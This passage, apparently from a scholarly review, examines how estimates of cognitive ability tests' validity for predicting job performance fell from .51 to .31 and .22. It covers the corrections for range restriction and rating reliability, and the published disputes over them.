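Hunter assumed the ratings had a reliability of .60. The square root of .60 is .775, and dividing .25 by .775 gives .32, an estimate of how well the test would predict the ratings if they contained no random error.

He then corrected for range restriction, using the U ratio:

corrected *r* = *rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

Hunter and Hunter report that the standard deviation of cognitive scores among workers was .67 times that among applicants, which makes U about 1.5. With *r* = .32 and U = 1.5, the formula gives .46.

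A correlation of .32 means the test accounts for about 10 percent of the variance in performance among the workers, and other things account for the remaining 90 percent. Applicants' scores are spread 1.5 times as widely, so the variance the test accounts for is 1.5², or 2.25, times as large among applicants. It rises from about .10 to .23, while the other .90 stays the same. The test's share of the new total is .23 / 1.13, or about 20 percent, so the correlation among applicants is the square root of .20, or about .45.

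This reasoning holds only if each extra test point goes with the same gain in performance among applicants as among workers, and if performance varies equally around that trend in both groups. Both conditions are plausible if the employer hired directly on the test score.

Hunter's estimate is an operational validity. He did not correct it for error in the test, because an employer has to choose people by their actual scores, which include that error.

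Both inputs were partly assumptions. The .60 came from earlier research on how closely two supervisors agree about the same worker, and Hunter and Hunter describe it as an upper bound. For U, Hunter needed the spread of scores among applicants, which none of the studies had recorded. He instead used the spread among workers pooled from all the jobs, as if everyone in the workforce had applied for every job.

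### Why the published figure is .51

Hunter and Hunter give an average validity of .45 across all jobs, almost exactly the result of the calculation above. The .51 refers only to jobs of medium complexity, as Schmidt and Hunter state in their 1998 paper, but people who quote the number often leave this out. The table combines Schmidt and Hunter's corrected values with the workforce shares, numbers of studies and observed correlations from Hunter and colleagues.

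| Type of job | Share of US workforce | Studies of job performance | Observed correlation | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managerial and professional | 14.7% | 36 | .32 | .58 |
| Complex technical | 2.5% | 17 | .32 | .56 |
| Medium complexity | 62.7% | 151 | .26 | .51 |
| Semi-skilled | 17.7% | 201 | .21 | .40 |
| Unskilled | 2.4% | 20 | .13 | .23 |

The medium group includes skilled manual jobs, upper-level clerical jobs and lower-level administrative ones. Schmidt and Hunter used this group's validity because the group covers most American jobs, and they say their conclusions apply mainly to those jobs. The choice is reasonable. The overall average is lower mainly because almost half of the studies were of semi-skilled jobs, which make up less than a fifth of the workforce. Weighting the five validities by workforce share instead gives about .50.

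The standard correction does not quite reproduce .51. With a reliability of .60 and a U of 1.5, the observed .26 becomes .47. The committee's tables give an observed correlation of .27 for the same jobs, which the same correction raises to .49. Range restriction may have been more severe than average in these jobs, which would make the corrected figure higher. The Employment Service also corrected coding errors after Hunter's analysis, so nobody can reproduce his results exactly.

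The summary of the 1984 paper gives a third number, .53, as the validity of "ability", meaning cognitive and psychomotor scores combined. Psychomotor scores predict best in the simplest jobs, where cognitive scores predict worst, so the combination has a validity between .49 and .59 at every level of job complexity.

### The 1998 comparison of selection methods

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 paper summarized 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. They also estimated how well each of the other 18 would predict job performance in combination with a test of general cognitive ability. These are the main results:

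| Method | Validity alone | Validity with an ability test |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample test | .54 | .63 |
| General cognitive ability test | .51 | – |
| Structured interview | .51 | .63 |
| Peer ratings | .49 | .58 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .58 |
| Job tryout | .44 | .58 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .65 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .55 |
| Assessment centre | .37 | .53 |
| Biographical data | .35 | .52 |
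| Conscientiousness test | .31 | .60 |
| Reference checks | .26 | .57 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .54 |
| Years of education | .10 | .52 |
| Handwriting analysis | .02 | .51 |

In a work sample test, the applicant does part of the job, such as repairing a set of faulty motors. An integrity test is a questionnaire meant to identify people who are likely to steal, fight or drink at work. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every applicant the same questions and score the answers.

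Integrity tests add more to an ability test than work samples do, although they are less valid on their own. The reason is in the formula for combining two predictors with validities *r*₁ and *r*₂ that correlate *r*₁₂ with each other:

*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

Integrity scores are unrelated to ability, so *r*₁₂ is zero and *R* is √(.51² + .41²), or .65. Work sample scores correlate .38 with ability, so the ability test already predicts part of what they predict, and *R* is only .63.

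Schmidt and Hunter treated the ability test as the baseline to which employers add other methods. It is cheap, it works for applicants with no experience, and thousands of studies support it, compared with 89 for the structured interview. They also argued that it has a stronger theoretical foundation, because psychologists understand intelligence much better than whatever an interview measures. The unresolved dispute over the general factor weakens this theoretical argument but doesn't affect the .51, since neither correction uses a theory of intelligence.

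The table's comparison is uneven because Schmidt and Hunter corrected the ability test for range restriction but lacked the data to do the same for work samples, job knowledge tests, peer ratings and several other methods. Corrected only for rating error, the ability test's observed validity of .27 in medium-complexity jobs would be .35, well below the .54 for work samples. Some of the combined figures also depend on guesses. For example, Schmidt and Hunter had no data on how reference checks correlate with ability, so they assumed a correlation of zero and acknowledged that a higher value would reduce what the checks add.

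Schmidt and Hunter give the ability test a validity of .56 for performance in training programmes. Adding an integrity test raises this to .67, and adding a conscientiousness test instead raises it to .65. They describe the validity for training as essentially equal at all job levels. Hunter's figures ranged from .50 to .65, but the highest came from only 180 trainees.

Validity was higher for training even before the corrections, with observed correlations of about .35 in the older GATB studies. The committee offered two explanations. Supervision, equipment and family problems have less time to affect performance in a training course than in a job. Training assessments are also usually written tests, so they may correlate with an ability test partly because the format is the same. This second explanation resembles the circularity objection to predicting school examinations.

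### The upward revisions

In 2006, Hunter, Schmidt and Le argued that the .51 was too low. The range correction assumes direct restriction, in which the employer hires on the test score itself. But restriction in the GATB studies was indirect, because employers had chosen their workers by other means, such as interviews and school diplomas, and the researchers gave the test afterwards.

The difference matters because test scores contain error. Workers took the GATB after they were hired, so lucky guesses on it couldn't have affected who got the job. Hiring therefore narrowed the spread of real ability but not the spread of luck. Scores reflect both, so their spread narrowed less than the spread of ability did. Hunter and colleagues calculated that when the standard deviation of scores falls to .67 of its value among applicants, the standard deviation of real ability falls to .56 of its value.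 Luck also accounts for more of the remaining differences in scores, so the test's reliability drops from .81 among applicants to .57 among workers.

Their new procedure removes measurement error from both the test and the ratings before it corrects for range restriction. They started from an observed correlation of .26 and divided it by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which gave .38. Dividing that by the square root of the test's reliability among workers gave .50. The range correction, now based on how much the range of real ability had narrowed, raised this to .73. Finally, they put the test's error back in, which gave an operational validity of .66.

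For medium-complexity jobs, Hunter and colleagues compare this .66 with .49 from an updated version of Hunter's original analysis. The old figure is about 25 percent lower than the new one, which is the amount by which they say earlier work underestimated validity. Their values for semi-skilled and unskilled jobs rose to .56 and .39.

The point about indirect restriction is mathematically sound, but part of the increase comes from using a lower reliability for supervisors' ratings. In the worked example, Hunter and colleagues used .47, taken from a 1996 meta-analysis, whereas Hunter had assumed .60. With Hunter's earlier figure, the validity would have been about .60. The new method also increases the error caused by any mistake about the applicant pool, because it makes a larger correction for the same ratio of .67.

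Schmidt and other colleagues published a similar reanalysis in 2008. According to Salgado and Moscoso, it raised the validities from .56 to .68 for high-complexity jobs, from .50 to .62 for medium-complexity jobs and from .39 to .50 for low-complexity jobs. *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology* (Schmidt, 2016), a working paper, updates the 1998 review to cover 100 years of research and extends the comparison to 31 selection methods. The best combinations were again an ability test with either an integrity test or a structured interview.

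### The committee's objections

The National Academy of Sciences committee had already rejected much of the original correction in 1989. It objected mainly to the assumption that the whole workforce applies for every job. People with advanced degrees seldom apply for minimum-wage work, so the applicants for any one job should be more alike than workers in general. The committee had no data on actual applicants and decided not to correct for range restriction, though it acknowledged that range restriction undoubtedly has some effect. By its own reasoning, then, its estimate is too low, but it did not know by how much.

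Later evidence partly supports Hunter on this point. Salgado and Moscoso cite a 1994 study by Sackett and Ostgaard, who compared applicants for particular jobs with national norms on a cognitive test. The standard deviation among applicants was smaller than the national figure by 3 percent for the simplest jobs and by about 10 percent on average for the others. Reducing U by 10 percent, from 1.5 to 1.35, lowers the validity in the worked example only from .46 to .42.

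The spread of ability in the workforce as a whole is less certain. The National Academies Press chapter puts the standard deviation of the cognitive score across all jobs at 53, while Hunter had about 61. With the committee's figure, the ratio of the workers' standard deviation to the applicants' is .80 instead of .67, which gives a U of 1.25. Salgado and Moscoso repeated Hunter's method on 630 samples from the original GATB reports and got 55, which is closer to the committee's value.

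The committee also thought that Hunter had assumed too much error in the ratings. In most of the GATB studies that reported reliability, the same supervisor rated the same workers twice, about two weeks apart, and the average reliability was .86. The committee recognised that this was too high, because supervisors remember their earlier ratings. It settled on .80 as a cautious value and noted that researchers had found reliabilities above .90 in the military. Those figures came from hands-on job tests, so they are weak evidence of how reliable supervisors' ratings are.

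Salgado and Moscoso have better evidence from 39 GATB studies in which different supervisors had rated the same workers. The average reliability of those ratings was .70, halfway between the two assumed values. The next table shows how the observed validity of .25 changes with each choice of reliability and range correction.

| Reliability of ratings | No range correction | U = 1.25 | U = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
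| .60 (Hunter) | .32 | .39 | .46 |
| .70 (Salgado and Moscoso) | .30 | .36 | .43 |
| .80 (the committee) | .28 | .34 | .40 |

The choice of reliability changes the result by .04 to .06, and the choice of range correction by .12 to .14.

The committee's other objection was that newer studies had found lower correlations. Since Hunter's analysis, the Employment Service had added 264 studies, with 38,521 workers. In these studies, the average observed correlation for the cognitive score was .21, compared with .25 in the older set. The correlation for the psychomotor score fell much further, from .25 to .13.

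The committee couldn't explain why validity was lower in the new studies, and called the decline a mystery. The old and new studies used supervisors' ratings and training measures in the same proportions. Validity had also fallen within types of job, so a change in the mix of jobs wasn't responsible. The new samples included more Black workers, for whom validities were somewhat lower, but this could account for only a small part of the decline. Range restriction was slightly milder in the new studies, which should have raised the correlations. Some of the new studies had pooled workers from several employers, who might have had different standards, but analyzing each employer separately gave about the same result. The new studies had no written reports, so the committee couldn't check whether they had been done less carefully.

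It concluded that the GATB had a validity of about .25 in the recent studies, .35 in the older ones and .30 overall. For about 90 percent of jobs, the validity was between .20 and .40. The .35 probably refers to the best combination of scores for each type of job, because correcting the cognitive score's validity of .25 for a reliability of .80 gives only .28.

The .51 is for medium-complexity jobs, and the committee's estimate for those jobs from the later studies was .23. Leaving out the range correction lowers the validity from .51 to .35, which is more than half of the difference. Using a reliability of .80 for the ratings instead of .60 lowers it to .30, and using the later observed correlation of .21 instead of the older .27 lowers it to .23. The range correction is still the main point of dispute. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) applied it only to predictive studies and estimated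 a validity of .22 from research done in this century.

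## Why have later estimates fallen to .31 and .22?

The two lower figures have different causes, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. The .31 rests mainly on the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) studies that also produced the .51. Sackett and colleagues reanalyzed those studies (online 2021, print 2022) and left out the correction for range restriction because they thought it far too large. The .22 comes from studies done in this century, in which test scores correlated less with job performance even before any correction.

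### A correction taken from the wrong studies

Most validity studies report how widely scores vary among the people hired but not among applicants, so they can't supply a U ratio. Meta-analysts usually averaged the U ratios from the few studies that reported both and applied that average to every study in the collection. This method works if those few studies resemble the rest.

Sackett and colleagues argue that U ratios usually don't represent the studies they are used to correct. The ratios come from predictive studies, because only a study that tested applicants can supply one. In some of these studies the employer also hired on the test, which can narrow the range of scores considerably. But most validity studies are concurrent, meaning that participants were hired some other way before they took the test. Concurrent studies made up 78 percent of a 2003 European meta-analysis of ability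 tests, 76 percent of one on integrity tests, 98 percent of one on work samples and about 80 percent of the GATB studies. In the other GATB studies, the Employment Service tested applicants but did not show employers the scores.

The European meta-analysis had U ratios for 20 of its 120 studies and applied their mean, 1.61, to all 120. Together with the correction for rating error, this raised the validity from .29 to .62. About half of the 20 ratios were guesses based on firms' hiring rates, which assumed that each firm had hired on the test alone.

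Hunter's U of 1.5 came from workers in all jobs, not from predictive studies, so Sackett and colleagues object to it for a different reason. They calculate that hiring could hardly ever narrow the range of test scores that much if the employer did not use the test.

### How much hiring can narrow the spread

Suppose applicants' test scores have a standard deviation of 1. If a firm hires the top half by score, the standard deviation among those hired is .60, so U is 1/.60, or 1.67.

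If the firm instead hires on an interview and gives the test afterwards, the restriction is indirect. Hiring then narrows only the part of the variation in test scores that goes with the interview. If *r* is the correlation between the interview and the test, and *s* is the standard deviation of interview scores among those hired, the formulas in Sackett and colleagues' paper reduce to:

standard deviation of test scores = √(1 − *r*²(1 − *s*²))

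Hiring the top 30 percent on the interview cuts *s* to .52. With *r* = .5, the interview accounts for only a quarter of the variance in test scores, and the result is √(1 − .25 × .73), or .90, so U is only 1.11. The table gives more of Sackett and colleagues' values for a test without random error.

| Correlation of hiring measure with test | Top 50% hired | Top 30% hired | Top 10% hired | Top 5% hired |
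|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the test itself) | .60 | .52 | .41 | .37 |
| .9 | .69 | .63 | .56 | .55 |
| .8 | .77 | .73 | .68 | .67 |
| .7 | .83 | .80 | .76 | .76 |
| .5 | .92 | .90 | .89 | .89 |
| .3 | .97 | .97 | .96 | .96 |

Sackett and colleagues found no other common hiring method that correlated more than about .50 with ability, the figure for biographical data and assessment centres. Structured interviews correlate about .30. Even a very selective employer using these methods narrows the spread of ability among hires by little more than a tenth. Random error in the ability test makes the narrowing in scores smaller still. With a test reliability of .80, a spread among hires that is .90 of the spread among applicants becomes .92 in test scores.

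Hunter's U of 1.5 means that the standard deviation of test scores among hired workers was .67 of that among applicants. If the test were perfectly reliable, employers would produce that ratio by hiring the top 5 percent of applicants on a measure that correlates .8 with it, or slightly fewer than half on a measure that correlates .9. With a more realistic reliability of .80, they would have to hire the top 10 percent on a measure that correlates .9. Most employers in the GATB studies would therefore have had to select on something close to a second ability test and reject nine in ten applicants, which Sackett and colleagues find implausible.

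They therefore made no range correction for concurrent studies. Under their principle of conservative estimation, a small underestimate is better than a potentially large overestimate when nobody knows how severe the restriction was.

### From .51 to .31

Sackett and colleagues put the observed correlation behind the .51 at .28, slightly higher than the .26 or .27 in other accounts. Correcting it for a rating reliability of .60 gives .36, and Hunter's range correction raises that to .51. Sackett and colleagues applied only the reliability correction. They also replaced the figure for medium-complexity jobs with one for all jobs, because the research on other selection methods covers all jobs. Finally, they added three more collections of studies.

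| Source | Studies | Observed correlation | Earlier corrected value | Revised validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATB, older studies | 515 | .25 | .51 (medium-complexity jobs only) | .32 |
| GATB, later studies | 264 | .21 | – | .27 |
| European Community (2003) | 93 | .29 | .62 | .40 |
| United Kingdom (2005) | 12 | .22 | .48 | .28 |
| All four, weighted by sample size | 884 | .24 | – | .31 |

Dropping the range correction accounts for .15 of the total fall of .20. Including all jobs accounts for about .04, and the three added sources for only .01. The European estimate is higher partly because Sackett and colleagues kept the rating reliability of .52 from studies in that collection and used .60 for the others.

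They also calculated an upper limit. The .31 would rise to .34 if every study had the most indirect restriction they consider plausible, with employers hiring the top 5 percent on a measure that correlates .5 with ability.

In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), who defend the higher figures, identify an error in these data. The 515 older GATB studies include 90 that measured success in training. Ability tests predict training success better than they predict job performance, so leaving those studies out would lower the estimate slightly. Ones and Viswesvaran also object that Sackett and colleagues left even predictive studies of ability tests uncorrected. That is inconsistent with how Sackett and colleagues treated interviews, but it has little effect because the GATB employers never saw the scores and the two European collections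 are small. Correcting a fifth of the European studies with a U of 1.6 would change the overall .31 by less than .01.

### Structured interviews in first place

The reanalysis also covered other selection methods. The lower end in the table is the validity that about nine in ten settings should exceed, after allowing for chance differences between studies.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Revised validity | Lower end |
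|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Biographical data, empirically keyed | .35 | .38 | .26 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | .05 |
| Assessment centre | .37 | .29 | .17 |
| Conscientiousness test | .31 | .19 | .02 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
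| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

Empirically keyed biographical data are answers to questions about a person's past, scored by how well each answer predicted performance in earlier groups. Like the other methods in the top four, they are usually designed for a particular job. Job knowledge tests and work samples suit only applicants who already know the work, so employers can rarely use them for entry-level jobs.

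Some of the changes have causes other than range restriction. The figure for work samples fell because a newer meta-analysis of 54 studies found a lower observed correlation than the review Schmidt and Hunter had used. The interview figure combines two meta-analyses, one of which had reported .70 by assuming that firms in concurrent studies had hired only 5 percent of candidates. Sackett and colleagues found no basis for that assumption and reduced that estimate to .45.

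Structured interviews also vary widely in validity, even though they rank first. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, recommend reading their validity as .42 plus or minus .24. An employer who wants to avoid a poor result might prefer biographical data, because the low end of its range is higher.

The 2023 article also examines what an ability test adds to a combination of biographical data, a structured interview, and measures of conscientiousness, integrity and judgment in work situations. Removing the ability test lowers the validity of the whole set from .61 to .56 under the revised estimates, compared with a drop from .66 to .46 under the older ones. Ability tests also have the largest gap between the average scores of Black and white test-takers of any method in the review, about .8 of a standard deviation, so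 an employer who leaves them out can hire a more diverse group with little loss of validity. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix*, a later paper, re-examines this trade-off using the lower validity for ability tests.

### Lower correlations in this century

Almost all the evidence in the 1998 and 2021 reviews of ability tests is from the twentieth century, and much of it is more than 50 years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was .16. Correcting for rating error, and for range restriction in the predictive studies, raised it to .22.

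The observed correlation of .16 is two thirds of the .24 in the older collections, so omitting a correction can't explain this decline. Even applying Hunter's U of 1.5 to every recent study would raise the validity only to about .30 with the standard formula. The 2006 procedure for indirect restriction would give about .40, still far below the .66 it gave for medium-complexity jobs in the old data.

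An earlier version of this analysis gave .23, which the 2023 article on selection systems used to move ability tests from fifth place to twelfth. This ranking is premature because many studies of the other methods are also old, and those methods' validities may have declined too.

Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity Coefficients*, also found a decline and offer an explanation. They first compared applicants for different occupations in four periods, using scores on the Wonderlic, a short ability test common in hiring. Applicants for the same occupation had become more alike, so the national spread of scores was no longer a good substitute for the spread in a local applicant pool. They attribute this to rising education. When an employer requires a degree, nearly all applicants have one, and most of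 the weakest scorers are out of the pool before the employer tests anyone.

They then analyzed 649 validity coefficients from GATB and Wonderlic data and found that both the observed and the corrected correlations had fallen steeply. At the extremes, ability explained 42.3 percent of the variance in performance in the historical data (a correlation of .65) and 2.6 percent in the contemporary data (a correlation of .16). Range corrections based on occupational applicant pools were now minimal in about three quarters of cases.

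On this account, the high validities may have been roughly right for the labour market of the 1950s but be wrong for an employer today. A low validity among modern applicants also does not mean that ability matters little to the work, because much of the selection for ability may already have happened through degrees, a method Steel and Fariborzi consider very inefficient.

### What the reliability of ratings changes

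Sackett and colleagues chose .60 for the reliability of supervisors' ratings as a more cautious value than the .52 from a widely used 1996 meta-analysis. They noted that reliability is higher in simpler jobs, which make up much of the research. The 2023 article on selection systems cites a meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues that found a reliability of .46 for managers and .61 for other workers. A single value that is right for other workers therefore corrects too little for managers. Using the managers' value for assessment centres, which firms mostly use to choose managers, raised the centres' estimated validity from .29 to .33.

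The choice of reliability has a modest effect for ability tests. The next table applies three reliabilities, including a higher value of .65, to the observed correlations, without correcting for range restriction.

| Observed correlation | Reliability .52 | Reliability .60 | Reliability .65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .24 (four older collections) | .33 | .31 | .30 |
| .16 (this century) | .22 | .21 | .20 |

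The largest difference is .03. No plausible reliability brings either figure near .51 on its own.

### Were applicants as varied as the workforce?

The critics accept the observed correlations in the older studies, and both sides accept the correction formulas. Ones and Viswesvaran also accept agreement between two supervisors as the right measure of a rating's reliability. They disagree with Sackett and colleagues mainly about how widely applicants' scores varied, which no one recorded in the GATB studies.

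The first detailed criticism came from Oh, Le and Roth, who identified conditions in which concurrent studies can have substantial range restriction. Sackett and colleagues replied in 2023 that they had never denied this, but that it occurs only when employers hire on a measure that correlates more than .70 with the test and accept 10 percent of applicants or fewer. They doubt that the average study in any of the meta-analyses met both conditions.

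The objection is somewhat stronger if employers combine several methods. If a firm gives equal weight to three measures that each correlate .5 with ability and .3 with one another, their total correlates .68 with ability. Hiring the top 30 percent on that total cuts the spread of test scores to about .81 of the spread among applicants, for a U of 1.23. But .5 is the top of the range that Sackett and colleagues found, and real hiring also depends on personal impressions and other factors that may have little to do with ability.

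Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (2023), thinks that employers select on ability even when they give no test, because they use education, interviews and other signs to judge who reasons well and learns quickly. People also move towards jobs that suit their ability, so workers in any one job vary less in ability than the population does. Both points are plausible, but if people sort themselves before they apply, applicants will also vary less, and using the whole workforce as the comparison will overstate range restriction.

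Ones and Viswesvaran use the standard deviations of scores that the GATB manual reports for every sample, instead of a model of hiring. Scores varied less in these samples than in the workforce. Dismissals, promotions and rejected job offers can also narrow the range, and a calculation based on a single hiring decision leaves them out. Applicants' scores for a given job vary only about 10 percent less than the population's, which a German study also found, so Ones and Viswesvaran propose reducing the workforce's standard deviation by 10 percent before making the correction. Sackett and colleagues had themselves called this approach hypothetically reasonable.

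This is the best argument for a range correction, but its numbers are hard to reconcile. If workers in one job have .67 of the workforce's spread and applicants have .90, hiring and later departures must have reduced the spread to .67/.90, or .74, of its value among applicants. In the table of hiring measures, reductions of that size appear only where the measure correlates .8 or more with ability. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023), concede that nobody has a solid explanation for the .67. They found that most of the GATB jobs were entry-level and that only 4 percent of the studies involved jobs requiring a degree. They also doubt that people sort themselves by ability, since most people estimate their own ability badly. If they are right, two of Kulikowski's mechanisms were weak in these data, and the .67 is even harder to explain.

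The difficulty would disappear if Hunter overestimated the spread of scores in the workforce. With the National Academy of Sciences committee's smaller figure, the spread among workers in one job is .80 of the workforce's, instead of .67. Dividing .80 by .90 gives .89, a reduction that ordinary hiring could produce. The validity of .32 for the older studies would then rise to about .35 with the standard formula, or .38 with the formula for indirect restriction. Sackett and colleagues report a ratio of .94 for the later GATB studies, which would leave almost nothing to correct. But the committee had found restriction only slightly milder in those studies than in the older ones, so the ratios probably depend on different comparison groups. On present evidence, a modest correction seems more likely to be right than Hunter's or none.

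Cucina and Hayes make a separate case for the national comparison. State employment offices used the GATB to advise unemployed people on which jobs might suit them. The applicant pool for that purpose was roughly the whole workforce, so Hunter's correction may have been suitable. Cucina and Hayes accept that the validity could be lower for an employer choosing among its own applicants, at least when supervisors' ratings are the criterion. They report validities still close to .51 when the criterion is hands-on tests of job performance.

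They also cite an older review in which the average observed correlation was .23 in predictive studies and .21 in concurrent studies. If range restriction were severe in predictive studies and slight in concurrent ones, the predictive studies should have had clearly lower correlations. For example, a correlation of .30 among applicants would fall to .19 with a U of 1.6 but only to .27 with a U of 1.1. The review is some evidence against Sackett and colleagues' argument, but it isn't decisive, because the two designs also differ in how hard people try on the test and how experienced they are, and some predictive studies did not use the test for hiring. The GATB studies can't resolve the question, because employers in both kinds of study hired without seeing the scores.

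Ones and Viswesvaran dispute that last point. They quote the 1989 committee's statement that employers had screened applicants with "either the GATB itself or some other predictor". They also reject the principle of conservative estimation because a deliberately low estimate is biased. That is correct, but a correction that uses the wrong U ratio is also biased, and its bias is larger than the low estimate's if the true restriction was slight.

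### Does the mix of jobs explain the difference?

Kulikowski objects to comparing .51 with .31 because the .51 covers only jobs of medium complexity, while the .31 covers all jobs. This explains only a small part of the difference, as the medium-complexity figure is .36 without a range correction. The objection matters more for particular employers. The old GATB studies, corrected only for rating error, give a validity of about .41 for managerial and professional jobs and .17 for unskilled jobs. The average of .31 would therefore mislead a firm hiring engineers, and Sackett and colleagues advise employers to look for results on similar jobs.

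Job complexity also makes the decline since the last century harder to explain. Cucina and Hayes point out that work has become more complex, which should have made ability a better predictor. Sackett and colleagues suggest that validity fell because manufacturing jobs became less common and employers came to value teamwork and helpfulness as well as output. Ones and Viswesvaran reply that ability predicted performance better in the non-manufacturing jobs in Hunter's data, with an observed correlation of .30. The move away from manufacturing should therefore have raised the average.

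This reply is a strong objection to the first half of the explanation. The second half could still be right, because supervisors who rate teamwork as well as output are rating something that depends less on ability. The objection does not apply to Steel and Fariborzi's account, because employers require degrees most often for complex jobs.

### Are the recent studies representative?

Ones and Viswesvaran suspect that the recent studies are a biased sample. By 2000, most specialists regarded the validity of ability tests as established, so another study confirming it was of little interest. Researchers may have published mainly when they had a contrary result or wanted to show that a new test improved on the predictions of an ability test alone. Both practices would favour studies in which ability tests predicted poorly.

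Their criticism addressed an earlier version of the analysis, a conference poster covering 114 studies. They noted that its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of .15 even after allowing for chance, and took this as a sign of uncorrected range restriction. The published analysis of 153 samples has a standard deviation of .11, which weakens their argument. Their suspicion about publication remains plausible, but they did not test it, for example by comparing published studies with firms' internal records.

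The later GATB studies are evidence against that explanation. The Employment Service ran them before 1989 as part of its own programme, so which results entered the collection should not have depended on how newsworthy they were. The average observed correlation in these studies had already fallen to .21. This doesn't show that the recent .16 is free of bias, but it makes a real decline more plausible.

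The critics have since written a paper together. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Hayes, Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, defends the continued use of ability tests in hiring and admissions. Kulikowski had argued in his earlier reply, as Schmidt and Hunter did, that the tests are also worth using because they are inexpensive and have a large amount of evidence behind them. A small firm would have to develop a structured interview for each job, and the 2021 reanalysis drew on 884 studies of ability tests but only 105 of structured interviews.

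Sackett and colleagues accept part of this. They write that ability tests are still worth considering when an employer needs something quickly and applicants have no experience, and that ability remains the best available predictor where training is long and expensive. They have not re-examined the correlation between ability and training success in light of their own criticism of range corrections.

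## Are the job predictions sound, and are they large enough to use?

In most of the studies behind the .51, the .31 and the .22, "job performance" means a supervisor's opinion of a worker. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* (Richardson and Norgate, 2015) argues that this criterion is too weak for the claims psychologists base on it. The paper cites evidence that height, facial attractiveness and ethnicity influence ratings, and that people in the same job struggle to agree on what good performance is. Ratings also agree poorly with other measures of work. In one analysis the paper cites, scores on work sample tests had a mean correlation of only .26 with measures of job performance, most of which were ratings. In another, of salespeople, general ability correlated .40 with supervisors' ratings but .04 with sales.

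Biased ratings can make a validity coefficient either too low or too high. If supervisors favour tall workers, and tall workers don't score higher on a reasoning test, the test predicts the ratings less well and the coefficient falls. Bias raises the coefficient only if supervisors reward something that goes with test scores but not with good work, such as sounding clever in meetings. The result for salespeople looks like an example. To find out how common this is, researchers need measures of job performance that don't depend on a supervisor's opinion.

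### Criteria other than supervisors' ratings

Salgado and Moscoso provide the broadest comparison. From the original GATB reports, they estimated the validity of general ability separately for five criteria. These are their figures for jobs of medium complexity:

| Criterion | Validity of general ability |
|---|---|
| Work sample tests | .55 |
| Supervisors' ratings of job performance | .44 |
| Production records | .37 |
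| Grades in training | .64 |
| Instructors' ratings in training | .53 |

All five correlations include a range correction similar to Hunter's, so anyone who accepts Sackett and colleagues' argument will think them too high. The differences between them are more informative. The correlation was .44 for supervisors' ratings and .37 for production records, which count what a worker makes. If supervisors' bias were the main source of the correlation, it should have been close to zero for production records.

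Work samples gave a higher validity figure than ratings, but they are themselves a kind of test. They measure what people can do when they are trying hard, while production records show what people usually do, which is what an employer pays for. Salgado and Moscoso suggest that ability predicts performance at full effort better than usual performance. The comparison also rests on few studies, since only 41 of the validity coefficients used work samples or production records.

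More recent data support the same conclusion. *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Nye, Ma and Wee, 2022) pooled 896 correlations from 201 samples, all collected since 1990. General ability had a corrected correlation of .23 with performance of core tasks when performance was rated, and .37 when it was measured objectively, such as by sales volume. For performance in training, the figures were .35 and .49. However, these figures come from a model that adds the same .14 for an objective measure, whatever the ability or the kind of performance, rather than estimating each figure separately. The .14 is good evidence that objective measures do not generally give lower correlations, but the .37 is less certain than it looks.

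In the same model, predictive studies, which measured performance some time after the test, gave correlations .11 lower than concurrent studies, which measured both at once. That would reduce the correlation between general ability and rated task performance from .23 to .12. Employers choosing among applicants need this kind of delayed prediction. The older review that Cucina and Hayes cite found no such difference, so the evidence conflicts.

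Validity might also fall as workers gain experience, if practice lets lower scorers catch up. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2024), in *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable*, tested this with historical data on 10,088 people in 31 American military occupations. They compared scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which combines mathematical and verbal scores, with how well people performed their own jobs. The interaction between test score and time in service was close to zero, meaning that a ten-point difference on the test went with about the same difference in performance among newcomers as among people who had served longer. This is strong evidence against a steady decline with experience, at least in military jobs. However, the study compared people with different lengths of service, and weak performers may have left early.

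The evidence that validity rises with job complexity is less clear. The trend is probably real but weaker than the older GATB studies suggested. In those studies, the observed correlation was .20 for low-complexity jobs such as driving a forklift and .30 for high-complexity jobs such as biologist. Richardson and Norgate point out that the later studies gave .18 and .25, a smaller difference, and that the figure for machinists and similar trades fell from .31 to .15. Salgado and Moscoso, who included reports written after Hunter's analysis, still found corrected validities of .32, .44 and .50 for low-, medium- and high-complexity jobs.

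### Learning the job

The usual explanation for these correlations is that people with more ability learn a job faster and more thoroughly, and people who know a job better do it better. Hunter (1986), in *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance*, tested this with path analysis. In this method, the researcher assumes which variables affect which others, then uses the correlations to estimate the strength of each link. In civilian jobs, ability correlated .80 with job knowledge, and job knowledge correlated .80 with performance. If ability affected performance only through job knowledge, the correlation between ability and performance would be .80 × .80, or .64.

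Correlations as high as .80 almost certainly include large corrections. Richardson and Norgate put the correlation between written tests of job knowledge and job performance at only about .3. Path analysis also can't show that the assumed causal directions are right, because the same correlations would appear if experience with similar work had raised both the test score and the job knowledge.

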